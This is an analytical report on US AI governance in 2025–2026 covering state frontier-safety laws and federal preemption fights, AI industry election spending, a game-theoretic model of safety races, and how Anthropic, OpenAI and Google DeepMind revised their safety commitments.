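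Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later change it through "chapter amendments". Hochul proposed using these to replace almost the entire text with that of SB 53, and City & State reports that legislators won only a handful of changes to strengthen her version. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the outcome to pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' opposing wish for stronger guardrails.

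The final law dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and gained a new state office to receive the reports. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the promised amendments on 27 March 2026. Enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

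In both states, the legislature voted for limits on release and the governor replaced them with disclosure requirements. Governors answer to the whole state and worry about losing employers, which may make them easier for a large industry to persuade. Both states still ended up with more outside scrutiny of frontier developers than before.

### The attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the idea. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses,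 but then decided the exceptions were too weak and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz voted to strike the provision after his deal collapsed, and he kept looking for another way to pass it. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in early December for lack of support.

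Days later, on 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives three reasons for the order: 50 different regimes make compliance harder, especially for startups; some states force "ideological bias" into models; and some state laws regulate conduct outside the state. The order assigns tasks to several agencies.

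- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list lose access to certain broadband funds, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already has such a law could keep a grant by promising not to enforce the law while the money lasts.
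- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers must draft a law for Congress. It may not override state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

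### What the order can and cannot do

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, treaties, statutes and regulations that a statute authorises can do that. California and New York can therefore enforce their laws as they could before the order, until Congress acts or a judge rules against them. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote four days after the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) sets out his objections to each federal step since.

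The funding conditions put more pressure on states than the rest of the order does. The broadband programme is worth $42.45 billion, according to TechInformed, and the order withholds "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its network. But Congress created the programme and decides the terms. The Supreme Court requires such conditions to be clear in the statute and related to the purpose of the money, and the link between laying cable and an AI safety law is weak. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. The AI order's drafters seem to have expected a challenge, since they applied the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

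The Senate's July 2025 vote further weakens the legal case for the order, because Trump revived a condition much like the one the Senate had just removed. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, several justices gave weight to Congress's earlier refusal to grant that power. Removing a provision does not prohibit what it would have allowed, so the vote alone would not decide a case. Even so, a state that needs the money soon may soften its law rather than wait for a judge to rule.

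The FTC has an even weaker legal basis for overriding state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. The FTC's theory is that a state forces a company to deceive customers if it makes the company change a model's accurate answers to avoid discrimination. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement expresses only an agency's opinion, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies.

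The remaining option is the task force, which has to persuade judges one law at a time. The order's passage on laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment may be the most relevant to SB 53, since a required safety report is a form of compelled speech. Courts have long allowed governments to require factual statements from businesses, such as product warnings, but a developer could argue that a judgement about catastrophic risk is not purely factual.

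### The Colorado case

The task force's first known target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to take care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was the first time the department had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

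The department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the department's two claims. The first was that a company can prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes only by treating people differently by race or sex. The second was that the Act permitted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Defenders of such laws would answer that a company can often remove a biased measure, such as a postcode that stands in for race, without treating any applicant differently.

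On 14 May, before any judge had ruled on the dispute, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on notifying people when AI is involved in a decision. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The change may well have left the court little to decide, since judges rarely rule on a law that has already been replaced. As of 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still considered it uncertain whether the task force would obtain any ruling before Congress passes a statute.

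The administration can claim a result without a court ruling, but it probably deserves only part of the credit. On the day he signed the Act in 2024, Polis asked legislators to revise it, and in 2025 they postponed its start date. By the time xAI sued, only weeks before the rewrite, the state had spent two years looking for a way to change the Act.

### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress has agreed more easily on narrower harms. The Senate passed a bill in January that would let people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The frontier safety proposal with the most bipartisan support came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

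The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House of Representatives discussion draft released on 4 June, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, and could regulate how people use a model after its release. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and let a federally licensed auditor examine them twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A violation could cost $1 million a day.

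Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats came out against the draft within about two days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption of state law was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

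Bullock had good reason to worry about breadth, because the ban on state laws covered the development of "any" model, while the federal duties covered only frontier models. California already requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data, according to the official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). A company could have argued that the ban covered that requirement too, as a regulation of development, even though the draft included no federal replacement for it.

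The draft's timing added to the problem. The ban on state laws would have begun as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have had a year to publish their safety plans and hire an auditor. Since all these provisions would have expired after three years, developers would have had three years of protection from state laws in return for about two years of federal audits.

People who want fewer rules also had reasons to dislike the draft. Auditing every six months goes well beyond what SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires, and is hard to reconcile with a "minimally burdensome" standard. Scott Kupor has objected that rigid legislation may be obsolete immediately. His objection applies to any statute that locks in today's auditing methods, though the draft left most details to an agency. The draft also offered only three years of relief from state laws, much less than the ten years the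 House voted for in 2025.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office shows how much the provisions had changed.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Any law aimed specifically at model development, for three years | New duties on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports |
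| Who must have outside checks | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Kind of check | Audit and risk assessment every six months | Yearly audit of compliance; continuing risk assessment for the very largest developers |
| What the public sees | Summaries combining the results of many audits | A redacted copy of each developer's audit |
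| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Department orders, for 45 days at first and then 90 days at a time |

The new thresholds fix a weakness in SB 53. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending could train a very dangerous model and still be exempt from most of California's requirements, but the July bill would cover it.

The bill's emergency order process would have mattered to Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of the company's models off the market. Under the bill, a developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order, and could then go to court. Such an order would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still say that an export restriction rested on different grounds.

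The July bill was still meant to displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill, all of which Trahan's office named. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a plan that would keep stronger state laws. Under this approach, called "floor preemption", federal law sets a minimum and overrides only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a law that requires fewer audits and allows larger fines is harder to rank. A floor also gives companies much less reason to support a federal law, because they would still have to follow the strictest state law.

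### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill's definitions would cover systems already in use. Supporters can reply that the bill openly calls for a pause on current work, and that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists because it may be impossible to enforce afterwards. This is a serious argument for covering some precursors. But a wider definition would deprive more people of tools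 they now rely on and make it harder to find a majority in Congress. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would also need a careful boundary, since developers already use their models to write code for the next ones.

### One national rule or many state rules

The first argument for a national rule is the cost of complying with many different state laws. A company that sells nationwide may need lawyers to study each state's law, and it could be unable to obey two states whose requirements conflict. Obernolte and Trahan cited the need for more uniformity as one reason for their draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

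Differences between state laws on frontier safety seem to have added little to developers' costs so far. California's and New York's laws share most of their text, and a developer can meet both states' reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the RAISE Act's final version because it reduced "patchwork policy". Most startups, whose costs the executive order stresses, fall below the laws' revenue thresholds. Costs could rise if a dozen states wrote conflicting rules for training or release, but that has not happened.

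The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger for laws on the use of AI, because a small employer or clinic may face different rules on notices and discrimination in each state. Yet the June draft and the July bill would both leave most of those laws alone. The state laws they would remove are currently the easiest to reconcile.

A second argument is that state AI laws are unfair to people in other states. Texans cannot vote for California's legislators, but they use models that California's law affects. This argument is not very strong in constitutional law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. Its strength as a policy argument depends on what the state requires. A published safety plan puts almost no burden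 on Texans, and they may find it useful to read. A California ban on releasing a model would affect people elsewhere much more, so the objection applied more to SB 1047 than it does to SB 53.

The best argument for state action is that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom defended the law partly by citing the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. In 2025 the House tried to block state laws before a federal one existed, which would have left frontier developers with no binding safety duties. The argument will be much weaker if Congress passes a strong standard, although states could still act faster when the technology changes.

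States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them, though the record so far is mixed. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York largely copied it, so comparing the two laws will show little about which approach works better. But the June draft in Congress borrowed SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds, its definition of a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and its 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines. A ban on state laws in 2025 would have left Obernolte and Trahan with less to build on.

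On the evidence so far, federal minimum standards that states could exceed would probably serve safety better than either a blanket ban on state laws or the present arrangement. They would cover developers wherever they are based and could draw on federal testers, who have access to classified weapons information that states lack. States could still respond if federal officials stopped enforcing the law. The main drawback is that companies would have less certainty, and even less if states began to disagree about more than deadlines.

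### What changes in January 2027

Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will expire. Trahan will have to reintroduce her revised bill, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches a vote. In the Senate, a Democrat will replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, probably Maria Cantwell, who worked with Blackburn to remove the moratorium.

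A broad ban on state laws is therefore very unlikely to pass in the next two years. A law setting only minimum national standards could pass the House, but it would need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump's signature. He has little reason to sign a law that protects the state rules he ordered his agencies to challenge, unless companies or voters persuade him that some national standard is better than none.

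The executive order will remain in force. Democrats could try to weaken it through the annual spending bills, for instance by barring the Justice Department from spending money on the task force. Trump could veto such a bill, but he would risk a government shutdown. The states won't have to wait for the outcome. New York starts enforcing the RAISE Act on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins.

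## AI companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections to influence who would write AI laws. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from Leading the Future, which is backed by OpenAI's president and several investors, and Public First, which is backed by Anthropic. The two networks want different laws. Meta spent separately, on state elections.

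### The networks and their donors

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws. By November 2026 it had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) takes this figure from Federal Election Commission filings. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025).

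The network wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that bad policy could cause America to lose its lead in AI, its economic strength and its national security (Fortune, 2025). Leading the Future says it supports regulation but believes Congress should take the lead.

Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First Action in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action wants more disclosure from AI companies, tighter export controls on chips, and no preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Both networks therefore accept the idea of a federal law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and what states should give up for it.

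Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July statement, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. This position differs sharply from Amodei's 2024 request for a less prescriptive law in California. Commercial advantage seems unlikely to be the only motive, since this power would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

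Anthropic also said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction probably matters less than it seems to, because Public First Action is a nonprofit that both pays for policy campaigns and gives money to super PACs, including $15.4 million to one for Democrats and $7.9 million to one for Republicans. If Anthropic's money covers the policy work, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on elections, and it doesn't have to name those donors. The group also had other large sources of money. In June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

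Meta has concentrated on state elections. Its American Technology Excellence Project supports state candidates of either party whom the company considers friendly to AI. Quartz reported that Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, justified the project by citing a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". Another Meta committee, Forge the Future Project, received $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million in the first three months of 2026, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*. Meta and Google supplied most of the money for a third committee, California Leads.

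### The Bores primary

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on a single race. That race was the 23 June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, was running. The district reliably elects Democrats, so the primary would in effect choose its next member of Congress.

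Leading the Future attacked Bores early, and he became a national example of a politician targeted by technology money. But by mid-June, groups with some funding from Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Stan puts the final sums at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Together these are roughly $2 million more than Sledge's total, perhaps because Stan's figures include some allied groups. Bores finished second to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

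Leading the Future's money alone doesn't explain this result well, since Bores had nearly twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. He also faced strong opponents in a crowded field (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*). Lasher had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman they were running to replace. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose endorsement might have moved many voters on the left, stayed out of the race (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so voters who cared about it had an alternative to Bores.

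The attacks may still have cost Bores votes. A dollar of negative ads might have hurt him more than a dollar of positive ads helped, or the ads supporting him might have annoyed voters who disliked money from the technology industry in general. He might also have finished lower without the attention the attacks brought him. To separate these effects, a researcher would need a group of similar voters who had not seen the ads, and there must have been few of them in Manhattan by June.

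Money explains why the race became a national contest over AI. If Leading the Future had ignored Bores, Public First would probably have spent far less on him. Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. A state senator considering a safety bill might well notice the $8 million campaign against the last sponsor of such a bill, but would also notice the $15 million spent defending him. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to an Intercept investigation cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

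### The general election

Both networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that they had put $8.5 million into the general election by late October, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Five percent of the two networks' primary and general-election spending would be about $3 million. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, still mostly in safe seats.

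Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". On that view, they pulled back because their support had become a liability. Another possible reason is that a network that wants support from both parties has little to gain from a fight over control of Congress, since helping a Republican win a close seat may anger Democrats whose votes it will need later.

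The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. According to Bot Mutiny, a watchdog group alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules. Committees must report their payments, but a payment to a new company reveals little if that company then pays others. No regulator is known to have ruled on the allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

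Voters often could not tell that AI was the reason for the ads. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both ads. Public First's super PACs also changed their position on Trump to suit the audience. A candidate's victory after ads like these is therefore almost no evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

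AI groups spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other competitive general-election race, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts AI spending for her at nearly $4.1 million, including her primary runoff. White also counts losses for several AI groups, including Public First, in other notable races.

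| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
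| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

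In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. But Republicans lost control of both chambers that night, and many of these candidates would have struggled even without AI money. The results show that the money was not enough for most of them to win, but not that it hurt them.

### Why a win rate says little about influence

Leading the Future hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that in 2024 helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry. Fairshake's method is to build a very large fund, punish a few opponents and give smaller sums to many likely winners. After the 2026 elections, its spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races.

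A group can have a high win rate without changing any result. Suppose it supports 90 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 90 wins even if its money has no effect. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) grouped Fairshake's races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

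White's combined totals for cryptocurrency and AI need careful reading because crypto groups spent far more than AI groups. She reports that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, with $74.7 million behind the losing side. About $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Brown won his way back to the Senate, so the figure mostly reflects the crypto industry's defeat in that state.

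A super PAC with a low win rate may still have influence. If a legislator drops a bill because she fears an $8 million attack, the super PAC doesn't have to spend the money, and the case doesn't appear in its record. A better measure would be how many bills legislators weakened or withdrew after a threat, but few would admit to it. Threats lose force when they fail in public. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that Brown's return has reduced that fear.

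Contributions to safe candidates can also buy influence. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim may be "a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can sometimes stop a bill. This would help opponents of regulation more than supporters, who need a majority to pass one. But Leading the Future also wants Congress to pass a national law, and that would require a majority too.

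### Meta's money in California

The industry did much better in races for California's legislature, which has already passed binding rules on frontier models. According to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026), Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on these races, and almost all the candidates their new super PACs favoured won. California Leads, the committee that received money from Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats running against more left-leaning ones.

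State law makes spending through outside groups attractive because an individual can give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, while these groups can spend without limit. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman 2026) found that technology interests supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to such groups. The industry says it is arguing for its interests as any other group would, while critics accuse it of trying to buy the legislature.

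Ada Briceño's campaign for the Assembly is a better example than Bores's of what money can do. She was a labour leader with the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her own polling put her well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Outside spending to help her was about $500,000. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November. Briceño blames the money for her defeat. Losing candidates have a motive to say so, but the loss of her lead and the size of the spending imbalance make her explanation plausible.

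Not all of this is AI money. Airbnb has other reasons to care about state law, and Larsen paid for ads in congressional races that supported AI regulation while funding a large committee for moderate Democrats in California. The wins came mostly in safe Democratic districts, according to analysts in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*. One progressive, Jackie Elward, won an Assembly seat even though a super PAC with money from two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million on her opponent.

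### Pressure from voters

Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. CNBC counted measures in ten states, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The measures proposed various restrictions on construction, and opponents of data centres cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These concerns are not about how companies test their models, so the results are better evidence of opposition to the industry's expansion than of support for a particular safety law. The results could still affect safety indirectly, since a company with fewer data centres may train large models more slowly.

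Polls on regulation suggest wider public concern. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans thought the companies were doing too little about safety, and Koltai cites other polls in which distrust of AI crosses party lines. Worried voters may not know what an outside audit is, or care whether the federal government or California requires it. The polls make it risky for politicians to defend the companies, but leave a lot of room for argument over what to do.

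Campaigns responded to this mood. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, including one that attacked Buckhout, the North Carolina Republican, for her support from an AI super PAC. It counted only two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so its claim that the message works deserves some doubt. Most of the ads were about the cost of living or political corruption. Still, campaigns rarely pay to repeat a message that does badly in their own polling. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

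### What the donors got

Leading the Future did not achieve its main goal, a Congress likely to override state AI laws. It opposed Bores, who lost, though its spending may not have been the reason, and it earned the gratitude of some members in safe seats. It had just over $20 million left at the end of the elections. Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose president is one of the group's largest donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

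Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It has some reason to be pleased, since the next Congress will be more favourable to its position and the candidate it opposed in Colorado lost. But the candidate it spent the most on also lost, and the Democrats won their majority mainly on other issues. Public First may have had more effect by weakening its rival's threats, because legislators who support a safety law can now expect that if one side attacks them, the other will probably help.

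The drawback of that protection is that the legislator then depends on a network whose best-known corporate donor would have to follow the law. The protection is also much weaker in state races, where Briceño had no comparable ally. Pulido and at least eight other Democrats with business support will soon be voting in Sacramento, and their votes on AI bills in 2027 will be better evidence of what Meta's and Google's spending achieved than the election results are.

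## Competition and the safety promises companies make

No federal law covers the testing of frontier models, so much depends on the developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a company will apply as its models grow more capable. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all since written versions in which some safeguards depend on what their rivals do. The main reason they give is that a careful company may be overtaken by a careless one. Three Oxford researchers set out this argument mathematically in 2013.

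### How a race can lower safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how much safety a team would give up to build a powerful AI before anyone else. In their model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

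A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures its aversion to a rival's win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity", but it could equally represent the money a company loses by coming second.

Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *d* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can raise its safety until these two values are equal, which happens at *s* = *d*/*e*. If it went any higher, the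 second team would cut its precautions and win. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an aversion of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, which is worth no more to it than giving up (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.35, the second team would overtake it, because winning with a safety level of nearly 0.15 would be worth more than giving up (0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07). With the same lead and an aversion of 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. A leader whose lead is at least as large as its rival's aversion can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

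More competitors raise the risk of disaster in this version of the race, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities vary evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the aversion is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is about 79% with two teams and 90% with five. With two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance drops to 69%. AI companies publish benchmark scores with every release, which gives rivals the kind of information that raises the risk in this model.

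The percentages are not forecasts, since the racing model leaves out much of what a real company has to consider. It omits liability, for example. If a team that caused a disaster also had to pay a penalty worth half as much as success, the leader's safety in the first example would rise from 0.25 to about 0.62, because overtaking would be a worse gamble for the second team. A penalty is a weaker deterrent when the disaster is so large that the company could never pay for it. Reputation can have a similar effect to liability, and some precautions increase sales because customers will pay more for a reliable model. Real developers also release many models over several years, which gives them time to see what their rivals are doing and to reach agreements.

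### What the companies promised, and what they promise now

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause the training of more powerful models if safeguards fall behind | 2026: a firm promise to delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| OpenAI | 2023: release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | 2025: release a highly capable model if safeguards are sufficient; requirements may fall if a rival releases a similar model without them |
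| Google DeepMind | 2024: put a model on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready | 2025: use of the framework's safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that requirement when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

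Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate most AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

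Neither promise applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. In the racing model, this is the dangerous case because *d* is small. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances as well, and clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so. But any company is free to pause, and the earlier policy was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

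The loss is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the earlier promise already allowed an exception. From October 2024, a footnote in the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite made this exception the general approach.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently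 not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

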